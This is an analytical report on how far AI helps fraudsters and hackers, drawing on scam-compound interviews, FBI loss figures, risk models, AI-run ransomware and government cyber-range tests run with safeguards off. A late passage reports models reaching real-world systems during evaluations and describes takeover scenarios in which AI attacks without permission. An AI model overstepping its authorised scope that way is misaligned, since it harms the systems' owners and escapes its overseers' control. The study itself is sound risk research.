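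Installing a free app is a much smaller favour than investing one's savings. The trial gives fairly good evidence that a 2025 AI agent could pass as a friendly human for a week, and some evidence that people would do small things for it. It doesn't show how many would have paid. But the agent may not need to persuade anyone to pay, because in real gangs the people who chat with victims hand them over to others for the payment.

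### Inside the compounds

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 and learned how the gangs divide the work. Most were low-level scammers, mainly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% looked for victims and built their trust. The other 13% managed the business, ran the technology, laundered the money and handled the final stage, in which victims invest.

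Other parts of the scam are cheap to buy. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. But conversation takes hundreds of people, which supports Schneier and Raghavan's view of where the labour goes.

The compounds also sort their targets much as Herley's theory predicts. One survivor had to find out each target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations so that the team could decide whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. If conversation took almost none of the workers' time, the gangs could keep talking to many of the people they now drop.

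The researchers began asking about AI in detail in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a rough draft for it to polish, or a victim's messages for it to answer, then copied the result into their chat with the victim. They also used it to translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French. Managers warned them against using Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine, to make victims believe they were meeting the person in the photographs.

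The researchers reached these insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample isn't representative, and 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every compound uses ChatGPT. But the scam network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 fits the same pattern. It used AI for messages and translation and was still recruiting people to chat.

Automation was more limited. A minority of the insiders described trials in which AI varied the opening messages or helped one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models.

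This reverses an assumption in the invented example, where a human conversation costs $50 and an AI one costs $1. Those figures may be roughly right for a scammer who could earn a decent wage doing something else. A compound pays its captives little or nothing and keeps them in debt by charging them for amenities. One insider's bill included a fee for "breathing seaside air". The China-based dating studio in Anthropic's report had to pay its workers, and it left much of the writing to AI. So AI may spread fastest among fraudsters who have to pay for labour, and more slowly in the places best known for industrial scamming.

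The comparison of costs dates from 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expect it to change. They consider full automation of the chatting inevitable because models are getting cheaper and gangs will copy any rival that profits from them. "Inevitable" is a strong word, given that the insiders had seen only small trials. The researchers still expect people to handle the final stage. Every compound handed victims to senior specialists at that point, because one clumsy reply could waste weeks of work. If AI brought in twice as many victims ready to invest, those specialists could become the next bottleneck.

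For now, then, AI mostly assists forced labourers rather than replacing them, and that may not be good for them. If AI lets one captive do the work of two, a gang that can't launder any more money needs only half as many captives. But a gang without that limit earns twice as much from each captive, so it has a reason to want more of them. With AI translation, gangs also no longer need to trap people who speak the languages of the people they defraud.

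Schneier and Raghavan asked whether it would be better or worse if organised crime no longer needed to abuse people to run its scams but could run far more of them. Police may face a version of that question, because raids on compounds free captives but also make captive labour riskier and more expensive, which gives the surviving gangs a reason to switch to AI. Gressel and colleagues recommend targeting the flow of money as well as the buildings. An automated gang doesn't need dormitories or guards, but it still has to turn its victims' payments into money it can spend.

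## What loss figures and risk models can show

If AI is helping fraudsters, victims should be losing more money. The best-known count of reported losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where anyone can report an online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losing $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. For the first time, the FBI also counted the complaints that mentioned AI, and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

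AI-labelled complaints therefore accounted for about 4.3% of all losses. The share was about 7.3% in investment fraud ($632 million of $8.648 billion), about 2% in romance scams, and about 1% in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment.

The average AI-labelled complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This gap doesn't show that AI makes each scam more lucrative, because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 71% of AI-labelled losses but only 41% of losses overall. Among investment frauds alone, the averages are proportionally much closer, at about $145,000 with the AI label and $118,500 overall.

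Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if none of the $893 million lost to AI-labelled fraud would have been lost without AI, and AI caused no losses in 2024, that fraud would explain only about a fifth of the rise.

### What the label misses and what it wrongly includes

The FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, so its use depends on what victims notice and report. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam. Someone who still believes in the investment won't report that a chatbot wrote the messages.

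The label probably misses much of the AI use in the largest category of fraud. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that rely on trafficked workers. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. If that is typical, criminals used AI in frauds worth about eight times the labelled amount.

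The $893 million isn't quite "a floor, not a ceiling", as one news article, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), describes it, because the FBI's label also covers complaints in which the criminal may not have used AI. It would include scams that only advertise AI, such as fake "AI trading bots", and complaints that mention AI because the victim asked ChatGPT about the scam. According to *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, 17% of crypto scams with active websites claim to sell AI products. TRM Labs also found that references to AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, and that victims' own use of AI tools accounted for about half of the increase.

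The FBI points to the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. They probably don't, but the gap doesn't show this, because it would be just as wide if scammers had committed the rest of the fraud without AI.

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would overstate uplift, because many of the same scams would have worked without AI. A gang that uses ChatGPT to polish its messages might have taken just as much from the same victims in 2021. To estimate uplift from losses labelled as AI-assisted, we also need $k$, the ratio of true AI-assisted losses to labelled ones, and $s$, the share of true AI-assisted losses that wouldn't have happened without AI.

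$$\text{extra losses} = \$893\text{ million} \times k \times s$$

Nobody has measured either number, and the answer changes enormously with plausible guesses:

| True AI-assisted losses | Share that needed AI | Extra losses | Share of all 2025 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As labelled | 10% | $89 million | 0.4% |
| As labelled | 50% | $447 million | 2.1% |
| Eight times as high | 10% | $715 million | 3.4% |
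| Eight times as high | 50% | $3.6 billion | 17% |

### Before and after ChatGPT

The FBI has no AI figure for earlier years, but its totals go back much further. The table combines the latest report with older FBI figures that the Bank of Israel reprinted.

| Year | Reported losses | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.4 billion | |
| 2018 | $2.7 billion | +93% |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | +30% |
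| 2020 | $4.2 billion | +20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have affected that year's losses much. Losses grew by an average of 43% a year in the three years to 2022 and 27% a year in the three years after. The slower percentage growth seems to count against the idea that chatbots set off a boom in fraud, but the increase in dollars was larger. Annual losses rose by $6.8 billion over the earlier period and by $10.6 billion over the later one.

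AI's apparent effect on losses therefore depends on which trend we extend. If losses had kept growing by 43% a year, they would have reached about $30 billion in 2025, $9 billion more than the actual figure, so someone could argue that AI did nothing. If they had kept growing by the same number of dollars each year, they would have reached $17.1 billion, almost $4 billion less than the actual figure, which could support the argument that AI cost Americans billions.

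Reported cybercrime was already rising before ChatGPT, so those years aren't a stable baseline either. ASIS International's *$4.2 Billion Lost in the U.S. to Cybercrime and Fraud in 2020* reports that complaints rose 69% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In 2021, investment fraud losses soared, according to the headline of Help Net Security's *Internet crime in 2021*.

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious rival explanation. Losses in complaints that mention it rose by about $2 billion in 2025, nearly half of the total increase. But a scammer can use ChatGPT and also take payment in cryptocurrency. About 74% of AI-labelled losses also involved cryptocurrency, so we can't subtract the losses linked to one and attribute the rest to the other.

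The growth of scam compounds could also explain the rise in losses, and the complaint figures fit this explanation fairly well. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about investment fraud rose by 84%, while the average loss barely changed, so criminals were defrauding more people. AI could do that by letting each worker talk to more targets, but compounds could also reach more people by holding more captive workers.

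Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose about 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by 36%. A change in how people fill in the complaint form, or in how the FBI records their answers, seems much more likely to explain this than a change in phishing itself.

Comparing types of fraud is a little more informative than comparing years. If better writing and cloned voices were behind the rise, losses from business email compromise should have grown quickly, since it depends on convincing impersonation. They rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while losses from investment fraud rose by 89% and from fake technical support by 131%. This is some evidence against a general effect of AI-written messages. But AI may have improved the emails without increasing the amount criminals could keep,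 because much of the money from business email compromise passes through banks, which can sometimes stop it. In 2025, the FBI and its partners froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts they pursued, and until recently most such cases were business email compromise.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, put investment fraud losses at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion, which makes it less likely that the FBI's figure is just a result of how it counts losses. But victims can report to both agencies, so the counts may overlap, and their agreement doesn't show why people lost the money.

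### An index of adoption

TRM Labs tries to measure criminals' use of AI directly. On its index, AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime rose from 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. Scams score highest, followed by hacking and ransomware, and drug markets score lowest. Some drug buyers distrust sites that look AI-made and complain when sellers post AI-generated pictures of the product.

The company scores each type of crime on how much of the activity shows signs of AI, how many stages of the crime use it, and how advanced the use is. It then takes a weighted average of the scores. Where it can't measure something, its own specialists judge it. A score of 54 therefore doesn't mean that criminals use AI in 54% of crimes, and the rise from 28 doesn't mean that use has nearly doubled.

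More importantly, none of the three scores measures uplift. If a gang replaced its translation software with ChatGPT and stole exactly as much as before, its score would go up. TRM Labs nevertheless subtitles the report "How the rapid adoption of AI by criminals has driven a surge in scams", a causal claim the index can't support. The company sells tools for investigating this kind of crime, so it benefits if customers believe the claim.

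The report's evidence on ransomware shows that criminals can adopt AI widely without a matching rise in harm. TRM Labs says most ransomware operations now use AI, at least for phishing and gaining access, and the number of active groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025. Yet total ransom payments in 2025 were flat or slightly down. JadePuffer, the attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish, gave the victim no reliable way to pay.

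Some loss figures are also easily skewed. Reported losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM Labs warns that the increase reflects a very small base and one unusually large report.

### Building an estimate from its parts

Murray and colleagues work in the opposite direction. Instead of starting with total losses and asking how much AI caused, they fill in their four-factor formula twice, once for a world without useful AI and once for a world with it:

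$$\text{uplift in harm} = \frac{N_{\text{AI}} \times a_{\text{AI}} \times p_{\text{AI}} \times d_{\text{AI}}}{N_0 \times a_0 \times p_0 \times d_0}$$

The letters again stand for attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and the damage. The researchers applied the formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

They also break $p$ into the steps of an attack, such as getting in and moving through a network, and assume that every step has to work. Small gains at each step therefore compound. If an attack has five steps with a 60% chance each (invented numbers), it succeeds about 8% of the time. At 70% each, it succeeds about 17% of the time, more than twice as often. Errors compound in the same way. If one expert puts each step at 60% and another at 70%, their estimates of the harm will differ about twofold, even if they agree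 on everything else, including the number of attackers.

To estimate the risk without AI, the researchers used past cases and statistics from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and had a specialist review each model. In one check, described in Murray and colleagues' companion paper on methods, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is reassuring about the reviewer, but the data are still thin because attackers don't publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks.

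The numbers for the world with AI are opinions, because nobody has observed them. The researchers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks): Cybench, which contains hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws. They asked experts, in effect, how many attackers there would be, or how often a step in an attack would work, if criminals had a model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached agreed to take part, and those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

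With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor explained all the increases, which fits the view that AI affects both how often and how well criminals attack.

There are good reasons not to lean on these results:

- In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' uplift was in places more than ten times what the simulated experts gave. They roughly agreed on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, which matter most for population uplift.
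- Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the largest result, for phishing, comes from asking what a model's skill at hacking puzzles implies about its skill at deceiving people.
- In two scenarios AI appeared to reduce harm. Part of the reason is that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, cutting off the rare, enormous losses that pull an average up.

One of the human experts also made a mistake, giving a figure for the world with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

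The method also assumes that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI, without safeguards. Many forum members couldn't get useful work out of a chatbot at all, so the result is an estimate of what AI could do for criminals rather than what it has done. However, the AI modelled is now more than a year old. The researchers also modelled a stronger AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks, and the estimated harm rose considerably further. Today's best models are probably closer to that case.

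Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about how much difference AI has made may agree about $p$ and differ only about $N$, in which case they know to measure $N$.

A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong than a claim that AI "significantly" increases risk. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures showed no effect, this would be strong evidence against the model. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. The FBI's ransomware figures would be a poor test, because they usually leave out lost business and many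 victims report no loss.

### Data that would identify uplift

Yearly figures are hard to interpret because AI, crime and everything else are changing at once. Murray and colleagues suggest recording the best open and closed models available at each date, and registering predictions before uplift trials begin. They also note that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon see enough attacks to detect changes in the number of attempts or in the success rate of a particular step. Counting attempts separately is useful because a loss total combines them with success rates, and AI could raise one while defenders lower the other.

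Comparing groups that AI should affect differently would help more than collecting more years of loss figures. Scam compounds use ChatGPT to write in languages their workers don't speak, so AI should raise losses most among people whose languages few scammers knew. Suppose losses rose by 30% among speakers of languages that many scammers already knew, and by 80% among speakers of languages that few did. The difference of 50 percentage points would estimate how much AI translation added, provided losses in both groups would otherwise have risen by the same percentage. Cryptocurrency and changes in the economy would affect both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

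Researchers could also study account bans. When an AI company shuts out a scam network, a messaging platform could check whether the network sends fewer messages over the following weeks, and banks could check whether it collects less money. Researchers could then compare it with similar networks that still had access. They would also need to know how the network recovered. If it hired translators and carried on as before, AI had been saving it wages, but if it switched to another company's model, the ban would show very little about AI in general.

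Police who raid compounds could look for the gangs' own records, which might show how many victims each worker handled before and after the gang began using AI, and whether extra conversations led to extra payments. Such records would come close to measuring each worker's productivity directly.

Measuring population uplift requires information about people who weren't criminals before. Investigators could ask everyone they arrest for fraud the same questions about whether they had tried it before and whether they used ready-made kits or AI, then check the answers against search histories and chat logs. Regular random surveys of the public would show how many people scammers contact and how many pay, without relying on victims to file complaints. If attempts rose sharply and a growing share came from first-time offenders who had used only a chatbot, that would be much better evidence of uplift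 than another record year for losses.

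## Whether hacking ability links ordinary crime to catastrophe

Hacking is harder to separate from catastrophe than fraud is, because much of the work of breaking into a network is the same whether the intruder then steals customer records, locks files for ransom or shuts down operations. If the victim is a hospital, an ordinary extortionist causes some of the same harm as a saboteur. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted a ransom, but their attack also caused fuel shortages.

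Breaking in is only one of the things a catastrophe would require, though, and nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about breaking in.

### From a break-in to a disaster

Attackers would first need access ($A$) to systems that many lives depend on. They would also need the intent to do serious damage, or enough carelessness to do it anyway ($I$). The damage would have to reach a large scale ($S$), hitting many places at about the same time. Finally, recovery would have to fail ($F$), so that services stayed down long enough to kill very many people. The chance of all this happening is

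$$P(A) \times P(I \mid A) \times P(S \mid A, I) \times P(F \mid A, I, S)$$

where each bar means "given that the earlier conditions hold".

Suppose the four chances in some year are 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% (all invented). Their product is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If AI doubles only the chance of access, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. If it doubles all four, the risk rises 16-fold, to 1 in 1,250. So the size of the increase depends heavily on whether AI affects the later conditions as well as access.

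Access to an office network doesn't automatically give control of machinery. Power stations run on industrial control systems, which an intruder may have to attack separately. A hospital is more exposed, since losing its ordinary computers can disrupt treatment.

*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), by Britain's government cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale. This is somewhat reassuring about thieves, but much less so about hostile states and terrorists, who may already want to do damage.

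Scale matters because institutions back each other up. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to a nearby hospital, but only if that hospital's computers still work. Attackers could reach many victims at once through a shared supplier, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did, or by running many attacks in parallel, which AI agents make easier.

AI might also make recovery harder. Sperisen and colleagues watched one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. They warn that agents may exploit systems that have been only partly repaired. A hospital that restored its files without fixing the original weakness could soon lose them again, perhaps to a different attacker.

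### What criminals managed in 2026

In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes this as the first confirmed case of its kind. The flaw let attackers bypass two-factor login checks in a popular tool for administering computers. The group planned to use the attack on a mass scale, but its own errors probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a fix is now available. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and that the model they used is unknown.

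The forum study had found no credible case like this, but a group with a zero-day has good reason to keep it off the forums until the attack. The case is also relevant to scale, because one flaw in widely used software can expose many organisations at once. But the group never carried out its mass attack, so nobody knows how many victims it could have handled or what it would have done with them.

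In JadePuffer, the ransomware attack that Sysdig described in July, an AI agent broke into the victim's systems, stole login details and wiped a live database, according to The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026). CyberScoop notes that the agent didn't accomplish every step, though it made the attack much simpler and faster for the person behind it. Many headlines slightly overstated the agent's role by saying that AI had run the whole attack by itself.

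Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who points out that a human still directed the agent and looked distinctly unskilled. The victim couldn't pay the ransom because the attacker hadn't supplied a bitcoin address, and paying wouldn't have recovered the data because the attacker hadn't kept the keys needed to unlock the files.

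The attack made no money, but it was worse for the victim than a competent attack, because a competent gang usually wants to sell the data back. An agent that can get an unskilled person into a database may lead a would-be extortionist to destroy data without being able to collect a ransom. Criminals depend on a working economy, but that offers little protection against damage they may not even have intended.

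In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

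Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency may have had new information, but the statements are also compatible. If existing attackers switch to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise even if the total doesn't.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were running hacking agents with software frameworks originally designed for authorised security testing. Attackers reportedly used one of these frameworks to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the frameworks' tools gave them no new capability, but it credited the frameworks as a whole with "an uplift in capability".

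The two claims are compatible because the frameworks mainly supply labour. They work faster than a person, search exhaustively and cost little to run, so they can find a forgotten password that no human would have the patience to look for. They are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect, though that could change if someone builds a stealthier one.

The agency added that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is good news for well-run organisations, but many organisations are poorly run. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November announcement, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. NCSC made this forecast while asking for investment in security, and the frameworks' record so far doesn't show attackers disabling hospitals or power grids.

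### The institute's test networks

The AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get through them without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A newer version completed it twice as often. That version was also the first to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

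On 1 December, the AI Security Institute announced results from Zero Energy, a much harder network. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models beat it in every run they completed. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

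| Test network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
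| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before.

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results are little evidence of what share of real networks it could break into.

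The test also made things easier for the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what an attacker could do with a stolen copy, or with an equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards, but not what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

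A victim's lack of a security team may matter more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that the model succeeded in every network attack task and every task on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is much better at breaking in but barely better at hiding should have more trouble with a company that watches its network than with a small clinic that has nobody on duty at night.

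Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but GPT-6 Astra later beat the institute's hardened network. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and the setup error could also explain part of the difference. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders, which would help show how useful the new ability is against a real victim.

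The cost per run is the part of the result that bears most directly on scale. At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost $168,000. If only 1% of real networks were as vulnerable to the model as Zero Energy, and failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, an attacker would get into ten networks for about $17,000 each. A gang could recover that from one modest ransom, and a hostile group that wanted to hit ten targets in the same week would need far fewer skilled people than before.

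The institute said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Everyday criminals rarely need anything so advanced, since the NCSC still sees them exploiting old weaknesses. AI can therefore help extortionists long before it reaches a threshold developers designed with catastrophe in mind.

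### How long criminals have to wait

Criminals usually can't use the strongest hacking models as soon as they exist. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and in September 2026 it reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. That may be because few people had access, because the safeguards worked, or because Anthropic missed something. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but the model refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk.

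Open-weight models then catch up, and developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027.

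The gap varies by type of hacking. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on a US government test of exploiting software flaws. NIST, the American standards agency, found that this put it ahead of the most capable open model as of June 2026. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated network attack. But TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, it never ran an attacker's code, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards but left Kimi K3's in place, and those didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

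Criminals may hardly need to wait for AI that can exploit old and simple weaknesses. The NCSC attributes much of the recent fall in attackers' costs to frameworks combined with either cheap open models or closed models from illegal resellers, who sell access without the AI companies' permission. A reseller's customer doesn't have to wait for an open equivalent, although any safeguards built into the closed model still apply.

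Moonshot tried to slow the spread of hacking ability when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data before the open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
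| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, before the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released version gained 47.7 percentage points instead of 57.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes gains in every area after much more training, particularly in coding. Most of the new hacking ability apparently came with that general improvement. If so, a developer can't remove it just by leaving out material about attacks, and would also have to make the model worse at ordinary programming.

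A criminal who wants a free model for hacking could also choose DeepSeek's, which did slightly better on Moonshot's test, so Moonshot could achieve only so much by acting alone. The company said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and its decision did at least avoid setting a new record. If every open developer did the same, the most capable open model would be weaker at hacking, and defenders would get a little more time.

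The value of a few extra months depends on what defenders do with them. AI is helping software makers find and fix flaws, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and hospitals that ignored last year's fixes may ignore this year's. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

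### Merging categories or failing criminals

The cases of 2026 support two different conclusions. Someone who thinks crime and catastrophe are merging can point out that criminals now have AI help with zero-days and share attack frameworks with state-sponsored groups. In eight months, models went from beating small, weakly defended networks to beating hardened ones, and open models are only a few months behind. On this view, a thief and a saboteur will soon have much the same abilities and differ mainly in what they want.

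A sceptic can use the same cases to show how little criminals achieved. The zero-day group spoiled its own attack. JadePuffer's operator attempted extortion but forgot to arrange for payment. The attacks that the NCSC saw used old weaknesses and were easy to detect. The most impressive results came from a government laboratory with the safeguards off.

The sceptic is right that access to a capable model hasn't made these criminals competent. However, mistakes that ruin a criminal's profit don't necessarily limit the damage, as JadePuffer's wiped database shows. Some mistakes would be easy to fix. A seller of ready-made kits could add the missing payment address once for every customer, and a better model might detect the omission. The known cases may also be unusually clumsy, because careful criminals are less likely to get caught or to leave clear signs that they used AI.

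But the merging argument goes too far if it treats access as all that a catastrophe requires. These cases show AI helping attackers get in, and the falling cost of an attack makes large scale more plausible. None of them shows a thief starting to want to kill people, or a country failing to restore its hospitals. In the invented example, this would mean doubling one or two of the four chances rather than all of them. Ordinary hacking is therefore evidence about catastrophic risk in a way that a rise in romance scams isn't, but it is mostly evidence about access.

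### Hacking without a criminal

Even an attack that met all four conditions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Scenarios in which hacking leads to extinction usually involve an AI system that acts against its operators. The danger then depends on whether the AI would attack without permission and whether anyone could stop it, rather than on criminal intent.

Zero Energy is also evidence about ability, since the models worked without human help. But the institute had told them to break in, so their success doesn't show that they would do it unasked. The incidents of summer 2026 are more relevant. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Because these models were being tested on hacking, the incidents are weaker evidence about how a model would behave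 in an ordinary job. But they show that a model can attack a real system without any criminal choosing the target, and that it may not need its most advanced abilities to do so.

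## Whether the same safeguards serve both problems

If one set of safeguards could stop both a romance scammer and a bioterrorist, it would matter much less whether fraud and catastrophe are the same kind of problem. AI companies use many of the same tools against both, such as training models to refuse, monitoring for suspicious use and banning offenders. But they also have special policies for the worst dangers, and these mostly don't cover everyday fraud.

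### Where institutions draw the line

The companies' policies cover harms of very different sizes:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, deals with "severe harm". That means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and still treats the older framework as the foundation.
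- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure. It covers the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".
- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe" harm, also without a figure, and since April some lesser harms from weapons and from AI that evades control.

All three companies leave smaller harms to other rules, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy. The EU's AI Act, which the code of practice helps companies follow, sets no threshold in deaths or money. OpenAI's framework for complying with the code doesn't include fraud among its four dangers, which are hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

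Individual frauds are too small to reach even the lowest of these thresholds. The losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 totalled $893 million, which would fall short of $1 billion even if they were all counted as a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm doesn't mention single incidents, so many small frauds could in principle add up to it, but AI's contribution would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

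According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The danger from fraud probably isn't novel, since scammers mostly use AI for things they already did.

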